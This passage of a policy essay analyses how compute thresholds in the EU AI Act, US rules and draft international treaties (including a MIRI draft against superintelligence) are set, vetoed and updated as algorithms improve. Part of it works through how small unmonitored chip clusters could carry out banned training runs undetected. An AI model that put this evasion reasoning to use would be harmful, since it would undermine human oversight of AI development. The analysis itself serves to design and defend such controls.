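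The Omnibus did not change Article 51. It amended Article 97 only to add two powers unrelated to the threshold. This was consistent with the Commission's preference in July 2025 to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of digital rules. Under one of the new powers, the Commission must adopt delegated acts on overlapping requirements for certain high-risk systems by 2 August 2027, according to the amendments reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 51(3) still has no deadline, and LexisNexis notes that the Commission may choose its own timing where the basic law does not specify it.

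### How many models are above the line

Public counts of models above 10^25 FLOP vary a good deal. In April 2026, Tech Jack Solutions reported 12 notable models, citing the database of the research group Epoch AI. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30. Developers are unlikely to have trained more than 18 such models in a month, so the two counts probably use different criteria, and neither report is a strong source. The higher count seems more plausible, because Erben and colleagues forecast the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and the lowest point in their range was 25.

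The highest point was 2,007. The wide range reflects how little developers disclose about their training runs, and a regulator can't plan its staffing around it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, produced a narrower forecast for a later date. They projected the total compute that developers would use for training each year and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. For the end of 2028, they estimated 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, both with 90% confidence.

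Developers would have to add a little over two models a month to go from about 30 in May 2026 to the bottom of that range, and almost nine a month to reach the top. Kumar and Manning expected the annual number of new models above either threshold to keep growing. For a threshold that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

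The legal count of models may be lower than public databases suggest. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even when the provider sells them under different names, while a database may list several of those versions separately. The legal count also leaves out models not placed on the EU market.

### Weaker duties in the United States

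Section 4.2(b) of President Biden's 2023 executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters had to report, and "thereafter update as needed on a regular basis". The figure of 10^26 applied until the Secretary had done so. This instruction was stronger than the EU's because it called for regular updates, and easier to carry out because no legislature could veto the result within a fixed period. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26 for models. It hadn't finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order and ended the duty to update, as any president can do with an executive order.

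Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, still fit the technology. It should favour definitions that are simple and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature has to pass a new law to change the 10^26 compute threshold. Under SB 1047, which was vetoed, an agency could have changed the figure itself.

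The first of these assessments is due within weeks. It will at least require officials to review the threshold on a fixed date, which Article 51(3) doesn't. But legislators could take a long time to vote on a recommendation, and algorithms will keep improving in the meantime. New York's RAISE Act also has 10^26 in its statutory definition, so the state legislature would ordinarily have to pass a law to change it.

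The revoked executive order was the only American provision that resembled the EU's model, in which the executive can both review and change the threshold. A law could easily combine the EU's stronger power with California's better timetable.

### Why judgement may beat a formula

A good compute threshold depends on more than algorithmic efficiency, which is all an efficiency index measures. Erben and colleagues list three reasons for changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Society's adaptation to AI and a shortage of regulatory staff may be reasons to raise it, the latter because a regulator that has to assess 200 models can't examine any of them closely. The drafters of a formula would have to decide years ahead how much each reason should count, whereas a regulator can decide later, when it knows more about the models and its own resources.

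The recent history of AI gives some support to this argument. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. In the meantime, several companies had released reasoning models, and only DeepSeek had shared details of how it trained them. Legislators writing a formula in early 2024 would very likely have based its index on pre-training, since most of the available research was about that. A regulator reviewing the threshold in 2026 can give more weight to what happens after pre-training, without asking legislators to rewrite the law.

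Erben and colleagues considered automatic thresholds and fixed review dates before tentatively favouring continuous assessment by a dedicated body. The automatic design they examined would tie the threshold to the largest training runs, so most of their objections don't apply to an efficiency index. Their concern that leading companies might reveal or hide information to influence the threshold still applies. Their stronger argument is that a permanent expert staff following training methods month by month should notice changes that an index wasn't designed to measure.

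Continuous assessment also has drawbacks, as they acknowledge. Companies can try to influence officials by choosing what to disclose and when, and an unexpected change may bring a developer under the rules. France and Germany's campaign for a higher threshold shows that governments will also press for one that suits their own industries. That pressure hasn't succeeded so far, but it's hard to tell whether the Commission resisted it or did nothing.

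A delegated act also makes the Commission answerable for the threshold. The Commission has to adopt a particular number at a particular time, and Parliament and the Council can reject the act. A directly affected developer may be able to challenge it in the EU courts. Under a formula, that developer's duties might change because a research group revised an estimate. The legislators who chose the formula would be responsible in principle, but they may have voted for it years earlier and since left office.

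Regulators can correct some mistakes before they do harm. Suppose researchers report that efficiency has grown sixfold in a year, but it then turns out that developers had trained their models on the test questions and real progress was only twofold. An uncapped formula would already have cut the threshold to a sixth of its previous value, when it should have cut it only to half. A regulator could have asked for a second estimate before acting. It could still use the index as evidence and explain any departure from it. This keeps much of the benefit of measurement without making the law depend on every new estimate. However, regulators can also make mistakes, and officials may be slow to admit them.

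### When the regulator does nothing

All of this assumes that the regulator acts, since a procedure that could take nine months is of little use if the Commission doesn't begin it. The Commission has had its duty under Article 51(3) for 28 months. If the compute needed to match the original threshold halves every eight months, it would have fallen by a factor of 11 in that time, to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. It would have halved twice in the more than 16 months since the Commission prepared to brief governments on its plans.

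The Commission is understandably hesitant to change the threshold, because leaving it alone provokes less opposition than raising or lowering it. Critics can accuse the Commission of deregulating just as models become more dangerous if it raises the threshold, while lowering it imposes new duties on many smaller companies.

Staffing is also a problem. The Commission's model-evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October 2026 the Commission was being criticised over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If the unit stayed that size, Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 would mean between three and eight models above 10^25 FLOP for each staff member. A staff shortage makes a higher threshold more attractive, but it also leaves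 fewer people to prepare the change.

Forcing the Commission to act is also difficult. EU law allows governments and the other institutions to sue it for failing to do something the law requires. Sweden sued after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts with criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. The General Court ruled against the Commission in December 2015, and the Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. That case rested on a fixed date, whereas a government suing over Article 51(3) would first have to prove that a change had become "necessary". Governments and experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

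Defenders of the EU's approach can argue that the delay has done limited harm. The Commission couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The threshold therefore had weaker consequences for most of the time it was going out of date. Providers could also contest their classification, and the Commission could designate a dangerous model that fell below the threshold. This is a fair defence of the past two years, but it gets weaker as more models cross the threshold, because the same small staff must handle every rebuttal and designation.

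The Commission's inaction is partly due to how legislators drafted Article 51(3), and they could fix the drafting while still leaving the threshold to the Commission's judgement. They could require it to publish a decision every year, with reasons, on whether to change the number. A government could then sue if the Commission missed the date, as Sweden did over a different deadline. Legislators could also add a default, such as halving the threshold each year unless the Commission chose another value by a set date. The Commission could still raise the threshold, lower it further or leave it unchanged, but it would have to act to stop the automatic cut.

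## The case for renegotiating thresholds between states

EU governments have accepted that a majority of them can outvote the rest on a delegated act. The United States and China have no such arrangement with each other, and a treaty limiting AI training would affect their military and economic power. Each would probably want to approve a new threshold before it took effect, so they would have to negotiate every change.

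### Who loses when the number falls

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and its technical staff propose lowering the limit to 3 × 10^23. One country has two projects planned at 6 × 10^23. Another has secretly developed methods three times as efficient, so it can train equally capable models with 2 × 10^23. The lower limit would stop the first country's projects but not the second's. The second country would therefore have good reason to support the cut and to keep its methods secret.

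Raising a limit can affect countries just as unequally. A move from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP greatly benefits a country with enough chips to train at that scale but does nothing for a country without them.

A formula agreed in advance doesn't remove this problem. A state that signs one accepts every future cut to the threshold without knowing whose projects the cuts will restrict. Unlike a company bound by domestic law, a state can refuse to sign a treaty or leave it later, and no court can force a major power to keep its data centres open to inspectors. A government may stop cooperating if it thinks rivals chose a threshold to block its projects, even if the threshold is technically correct.

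This argument is strongest when the threshold triggers a ban. If crossing it only meant filing a report, a state would lose little when the threshold changed, and might well leave the updates to a formula or an expert body.

### Limits that firmware can't enforce

*Part III* of a report series on FlexHEG chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives a more practical reason for renegotiation. An agreement that relied on these chips would have to specify which chips must carry the protected processor, and how many unprotected ones an owner may connect in a single cluster. If the parties later tightened the first limit so that a previously exempt mid-range chip needed the processor, a country with its own chip factories could keep making the old version. New firmware couldn't prevent this, because it only runs on chips that have the processor. Aarne and Petrie conclude that states would have to negotiate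 these limits at the start and then renegotiate them continuously.

States might tighten the limits if inspectors struggled to oversee unprotected clusters, or if models trained on those clusters proved more dangerous than expected. They might loosen them if oversight worked well, or if better safeguards made particular capabilities less dangerous. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to keep up with the state of the art, but they expect its member states to set the limits by some form of consensus.

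They also suggest that an agreement could make later changes easier by requiring owners to register even fairly weak data-centre chips, since a register is cheap to keep. If those chips later turned out to be dangerous, the authorities would already know where they were and could extend inspections to them.

The argument applies to chips and clusters, and doesn't show that every training threshold needs new consent. Where chips have the protected processor, a signed update could change the training limit directly. A country that imports all its AI chips also gains less from the argument, because it has much less bargaining power when its suppliers can refuse to sell it unprotected chips.

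### The procedure in the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a draft treaty with a detailed procedure for changing thresholds by consent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades, because they think it could cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. The draft has three compute thresholds:

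| Threshold | Level | Rule above it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No post-training, including of models that predate the treaty |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Training only with prior approval, and under monitoring |

All three are well below the EU's 10^25 FLOP. The Strict Threshold is also lower than the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. They chose a low number partly to leave room for better algorithms. They assume the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and warn that at this rate ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The draft also restricts research into better training methods so that the thresholds wouldn't have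 to keep falling.

Two bodies share control of the thresholds. The Coalition Technical Body, an expert staff under a Director-General, can test models trained within the limits and propose changes. The Executive Council supervises it. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body's decisions.

If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless both Council members approve it. An ordinary change appears to stand unless a member vetoes it, so if the Council can't decide, an ordinary change would remain in place but an emergency one would end. Article III leaves unclear whether the Director-General could issue the same emergency change again on day 31, which would make the thirty-day limit nearly meaningless.

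The emergency power also covers the size of cluster that an owner may run without monitoring, which the draft sets at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only ten weeks to perform 10^23. If the Director-General cut the Strict Threshold tenfold, to 10^23, and left the cluster limit alone, somebody could complete a banned run on unmonitored chips. Any large cut to the training threshold would therefore also require changing the chip limits, which Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate.

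States outside the Council can recommend amendments, and the Council may invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote, and the two leading powers decide. For these other states, this is closer to regulation by two foreign governments than to renegotiation. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each member had an independent 90% chance of approving a proposal, it would pass 81% of the time with two members, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

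### A veto, step by step

Suppose the treaty is in force and the technical body discovers that a training technique it has approved works much better than anyone expected, so a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP can now match what used to take 10^24. Such a jump is quite possible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2.

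On 1 March, the Director-General lowers the Strict Threshold to 2 × 10^23. An American company was about to start a run of 5 × 10^23, which is now illegal. China's planned runs are all below 10^23, so the cut doesn't affect them. The United States objects that the tests exaggerate the gain and that the cut harms only an American project. It refuses to approve the change, and after thirty days the threshold goes back to 10^24.

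The American company still can't start training. Under Article IV, any run above the Monitored Threshold needs written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The Chinese inspector refuses, so the run stays on hold even though it would use only half the legal maximum of compute. The United States could retaliate by refusing to approve Chinese runs. If both countries kept refusing, neither could train above 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the official limit.

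Both would then have a reason to compromise. They might settle on 5 × 10^23, or keep the lower threshold and exempt the American project if it were for something like medical research, since the draft allows exemptions for activities that the Director-General considers safe. The veto would have led to a negotiation, but it would not by itself have allowed the United States to train.

Vetoing a cut to the Monitored Threshold would be far more effective. Developers don't have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors have nothing to refuse. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the research restrictions, a run just below 10^22 FLOP would match an original 10^24 FLOP run after a little over four years. Either Council member could block the cut needed to supervise such runs, and developers could then carry out training equivalent to what the treaty once banned without needing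 approval.

### Two drafts with fewer details

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21. The draft treaty recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve, and it would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban threshold. That is frequent enough to deal with ordinary progress, but the article on revisions has no voting rule. Under general treaty law, an amendment doesn't bind a state that hasn't accepted it unless the treaty provides otherwise. If one country did not accept a new threshold, the parties could end up with different limits.

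Miotti wanted an international agency to take over adjusting both thresholds. But the states would promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it, so they would have to settle the hardest question, who controls the agency, after signing.

The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, this definition would exclude the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers now commonly use for training. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations. A badly worded unit could weaken a threshold more than several years of algorithmic progress would, and states would need to renegotiate the wording too.

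*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty but doesn't give a number for the compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. A model above the threshold would need audits, and states would have to pause its development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable.

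Because crossing this threshold leads to an audit rather than an automatic ban, states might be willing to leave the number to experts. But Scholefield and colleagues don't explain what would happen if the American and Chinese experts disagreed. They noted in early 2025 that China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Somebody would have to decide which of these could speak for China.

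| Proposal | Starting thresholds | Who changes them | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 and 10^21 FLOP | States in conference, later an agency | Review at least once a year |
| Scholefield and colleagues | None | AI safety institutes | None set |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, 10^23 and 10^22 FLOP | Technical body, subject to veto | At any time, with a thirty-day limit on emergency changes |

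Even the starting number would be hard to agree on. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found that they would begin regulation at levels ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10,000. These proposals all came from researchers and campaigners who wanted a treaty. Governments with their own projects to protect would probably disagree at least as much.

### Deadlock, delay and unrelated bargains

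A consensus rule makes deadlock likely. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one government under pressure from its industry can't relax the thresholds alone. This holds for open attempts to raise the thresholds, but either side could also block the cuts needed to keep up with better algorithms. The draft's restrictions on research would reduce the need for such cuts, though Scher and colleagues accept that some algorithmic progress may be impossible to stop.

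One remedy would be to keep an emergency cut in force until both Council members agreed to lift it. But an overcautious or biased Director-General could then stop a country's projects indefinitely, since dismissing the Director-General also takes consensus. Few governments would accept that. They might be more willing to accept an emergency cut that lasted six months instead of thirty days, which would give negotiators more time without making the cut permanent.

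Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If that is right, routine renegotiation could achieve little for years and then a great deal in a few weeks. A procedure agreed beforehand would help then, because governments wouldn't have to argue about who may propose a new threshold and who must approve it.

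If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it improves by only about 9% in thirty days, so a month of talks matters little. But the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues schedules full review conferences every three years, and efficiency would grow 27-fold between them. To deal with this, the draft lets the technical body change thresholds between conferences without a formal amendment. Even an annual update would be difficult if national parliaments had to ratify each new number.

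States may also delay agreement on a threshold to win concessions on another issue. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026 shows how easily AI and trade negotiations mix. According to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), it produced an extended tariff truce, a Chinese promise to buy American coal and a new dialogue on AI. If the two countries already had a compute threshold, it would have been negotiated alongside trade.

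But governments can keep subjects apart when they want to. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that negotiators had kept export controls on chips out of their discussion of the alert system. Trading across subjects can also make a fair deal possible. In the veto case above, the United States would have lost a project under the lower threshold, while China would have lost nothing. China could have offered something in return, such as better terms of trade, and both might have preferred that to a standoff. But a quarrel over tariffs could then reopen a safety limit that both sides had considered settled.

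A state can also threaten to leave. Scher and colleagues try to discourage withdrawal by requiring a departing state to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The state also remains exposed to sanctions, sabotage or even military strikes if it goes on to develop superintelligence. These terms might deter a smaller country, but it is hard to see who would impose them on the United States or China, so either could still threaten to leave to influence a threshold.

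### What governments are discussing in late 2026

The actual talks between the United States and China are much less ambitious. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither commitment includes a compute threshold. The International Business Times article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, republished by ChinaTechNews (2026), quotes both governments' statements. The commitments in them are nearly identical, although the American statement uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one refers to AI.

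In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

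Even for the incident channel, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement a week later of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The thresholds in that headline concern how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other, not how much compute a developer may use. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

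*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Mandatory testing would need some rule for deciding which models to test. A compute threshold is an obvious candidate, but the reported demands don't include a number.

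The United States and China have no shared threshold to renegotiate. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Exchanging testing methods would fit that first stage. It could also help the two governments negotiate a threshold later, because they are more likely to agree on how far algorithms have improved if they test models in similar ways.

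## Whether a threshold should follow capability, the frontier or risk

Suppose American and Chinese testers agree that training methods became three times as efficient last year. Their governments could still disagree about whether to lower, raise or keep a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and any of these choices could be described as keeping up with algorithmic progress. They would divide the threshold by three to keep restricting the same capabilities, but multiply it by five to restrict only the most advanced models, because the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. After one year, the two results would differ by a factor of 15. If the governments wanted to limit harm, they would also have to judge how well hospitals, banks and software companies could now cope with AI, and they might leave the threshold unchanged.

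### Two effects of better algorithms

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets every developer get a better model from the same budget. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already drawn this distinction for training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both ways, estimating how much less compute a given capability takes over time and how much more capability a given amount of compute yields.

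The access effect can be large. Training a program to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to cheaper chips as well as better algorithms.

To show how the effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a smaller company and an individual who all want to train a model with some new capability. Suppose this takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, efficiency triples each year, and the three can afford 10^26, 10^25 and 10^22 FLOP. The large investor can train the model after one year, the company after about three and the individual after more than nine. But the same progress multiplies everybody's effective compute. By the time the company can train the model, the large investor still has ten times as much effective compute and has probably found other capabilities.

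In practice the gap may widen. Leading developers have raised their spending quickly. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4 three years later. Leading developers also keep their best methods private. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that many improvements work better at larger scale. Developers who kept up with the frontier gained efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands, far more than those who stayed small.

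The gap between low-budget developers and the frontier can also close. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost no accuracy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models a race in which low-budget developers eventually catch up with the frontier as long as some progress reaches the whole field, though secrecy at the leading companies could slow them down a lot.

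### Keeping capability constant

Anyone worried mainly about the access effect will want the threshold to fall. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) builds on the MIRI draft treaty, which he co-wrote, to examine how governments could keep the option of stopping dangerous AI development. He argues that the threshold has to come down if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than it allows. This holds however good the best models have become by then, because a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is just as useful to the amateur even if a company elsewhere has a better one.

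Barnett wants to stop dangerous models at the training stage because governments have few good options afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, other states couldn't verify that no copies remained.

A falling threshold gradually reaches start-ups and academics whom nobody meant to regulate, the regulatory dilemma that Heim and Koessler describe. According to the historical counts that Kumar and Manning used to check their forecast, developers had trained 4 notable models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2023, 19 with more than 10^24 and 54 with more than 10^23. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP would have covered more than thirteen times as many models, and probably many more than that, because the counts leave out most small models that never became prominent.

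At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000. A yearly audit or a published risk framework would cost a university group far more than the training, and the model might not be worth regulating. If small developers gain less from new methods, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, an index based on frontier models will overstate these developers' progress and lower the threshold too far for them.

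### Following the frontier

Aarne and Petrie accept that any given capability will take less and less compute, but they don't think a threshold has to fall as a result. Their argument starts from the performance effect, meaning that better algorithms usually help large training runs too. Developers with the most compute should therefore stay ahead, and they can use their stronger models to build defences that make older capabilities less dangerous by the time others acquire them. An international agreement would then only need to govern what Aarne and Petrie call the "ever-moving frontier".

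The defenders' head start depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a leading company finds that its new model can break into widely used software. If efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the company's compute can match that model about two years later. If efficiency grows sixtyfold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, it takes about seven months. Defenders might be able to repair much of the vulnerable software in two years, but they would have to rush to do so in seven months.

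The EU AI Act arguably follows the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler point out that if legislators had meant the most advanced models of 2024, legal certainty would have required them to name the date. On this reading, the Commission should raise its threshold as the largest models grow. Yet the Act also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, and these normally justify lowering it.

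A rising threshold also keeps the regulator's work manageable. Kumar and Manning expect that covering only models within a factor of about three of the largest training run's compute, instead of a factor of ten, would roughly halve the number of new models covered each year, to between 6 and 8. They expect a factor of about thirty to raise the number to between 20 and 24. They also say that the choice between a fixed threshold and a frontier-based one depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

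Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, proposes raising the threshold in steps. Regulators would require tests of every model in the next generation and, if none proved dangerous, raise the threshold above that generation. Start-ups would not have to run the tests. But a clean result goes out of date as methods improve. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP passes its tests and efficiency then triples annually, a run of the same size two years later has nine times the effective compute. The article leaves open what regulators should do when smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

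The case for following the frontier depends on leaders turning their advantage into protection in time. Scher and colleagues doubt they will. They think defenders may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but expect a period in which AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured. In biology, defence may never catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. If progress reaches a ceiling, leaders may not have a better model to defend with, although they could run more copies of the model they have.

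Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of computing might turn out to be a serious threat. In that case they would rely on police and intelligence agencies equipped with AI, because recalling the consumer chips already in circulation would be impractical. That seems reasonable for fraud or ordinary hacking, but it is much less reassuring for a weapon that needs to work only once.

### Keeping risk constant

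A regulator who wants to keep risk constant needs an efficiency index and also some idea of how well society is coping. The adjustment could look like this:

threshold = T₀ × D / E

A threshold that follows risk would be T₀ × D/E, where T₀ is the original threshold, E is the efficiency index, and D is how many times more effective compute a model can have than on the base date before it poses the original level of risk. If E is 3 and society copes no better than before, D is 1 and a threshold of 10^25 falls to 3.3 × 10^24. If better defences have raised D to 2, the threshold falls to 6.7 × 10^24. It stays at 10^25 if D is 3 and rises if D is higher.

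This is why Heim and Koessler think efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. But the limit holds only if D is at least 1, and some of the developments they list could lower it below that. Malicious users may become more numerous or more skilled, and attackers may gain more from AI than defenders do. If D fell to 0.5 while E rose to 3, the threshold would have to fall sixfold to keep risk constant, twice as much as under the index alone.

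No efficiency index includes D, which would be very hard to estimate. D depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how able they are, on whether a given capability favours attack or defence, and on how well public institutions handle emergencies. It also differs between fields. Society might tolerate four times as much effective compute as before in models that help hackers, but no increase in models that help design pathogens. A single threshold would have to follow the more worrying field, and so would over-regulate everything else.

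Regulators can set separate thresholds for different kinds of model. President Biden's executive order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. Heim and Koessler weren't sure that this made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so many developers could cross even a low threshold, and data quality matters more to what these tools can do.

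The right threshold can change as regulators learn more, even when the risk stays the same. Regulators have set today's thresholds largely out of caution, since they don't know how much compute makes a model dangerous. Heim and Koessler expect such thresholds to rise as regulators learn that some large models are harmless.

They also criticise the EU AI Act for naming "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to amend the threshold, and suspect that this reflects a misunderstanding. More efficient chips don't make a given training run any riskier. They matter only because more developers can afford to cross the threshold, which may be a reason to raise it and spare those developers the burden. Raising it also means accepting more risk. The Act's examples leave out better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope.

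### When the threshold reaches unmonitored chips

A threshold that keeps falling eventually reaches a level at which people can train without anyone noticing. The MIRI draft, with its ban above 10^24 FLOP, leaves clusters unmonitored up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, performs 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, an indexed ban falls from 10^24 to 10^22 after

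t = ln 100 / ln r

years. That is 4.2 years at threefold progress and 1.1 years at sixtyfold, the two ends of the range that Barnett cites. Somebody willing to run the chips for longer could break the ban undetected much earlier:

| Length of run on 16 H100 chips | Compute used | Time until the ban falls to that level, at threefold progress | At sixtyfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
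| Three months | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 years | 6 months |
| One year | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months | 2 months |

Lowering the threshold makes these runs illegal but doesn't help inspectors find them. Once the threshold falls to 10^22 FLOP, a single H100 could complete a banned run in about four months.

The dates are rough. They would be earlier if owners ran their chips at more than half of peak speed, and later if small runs gain less from new methods than large ones. Control would be lost an unknown time after an unmonitored cluster matched the original 10^24 limit, because Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level they considered dangerous.

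The obvious response is to monitor more hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored compute must either grow as efficiency improves or be large from the start. If the 16-chip limit shrank to match threefold annual progress, it would be about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half years. At sixtyfold annual progress, it would reach one chip in eight months.

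Within the first year, a university department or small company with one standard eight-chip server would have to move it to a monitored facility and use it remotely, or accept inspectors. Inspectors would also have trouble finding all these owners. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 chips is therefore already ambitious.

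Ordinary computers come next. Aarne and Petrie note that the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Restricting research instead

Scher and colleagues would rather slow algorithmic progress than extend monitoring to home computers as algorithms improve. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across small sites, and better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or allowed under supervision. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks could continue. Training runs above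 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

If the restrictions worked, an indexed ban's threshold would fall much more slowly. It would take 25 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 if efficiency grew by only 20% a year, compared with 4.2 years if efficiency tripled annually.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, even though researchers need chips to test their ideas. It recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal ones.

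Ideas are harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that so few people do the work. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and inspectors could interview them and track where they worked. Barnett is more cautious about verification. Researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and a state might refuse to open its classified programmes even if it had nothing to hide. AI companies are also racing to automate their research, and interviews with human researchers are of little use if AI systems make the discoveries.

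The restrictions would also limit scientific freedom, and Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions could face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Under a 1946 law, the government has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates the right to free speech.

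Whether such severe measures are justified depends largely on whether defences can keep up. If Aarne and Petrie are right that leading developers can protect everybody else, there is little need to restrict research. But if some capabilities are too dangerous to spread at all, a compute threshold without research restrictions only delays their spread.

### Reporting duties and bans

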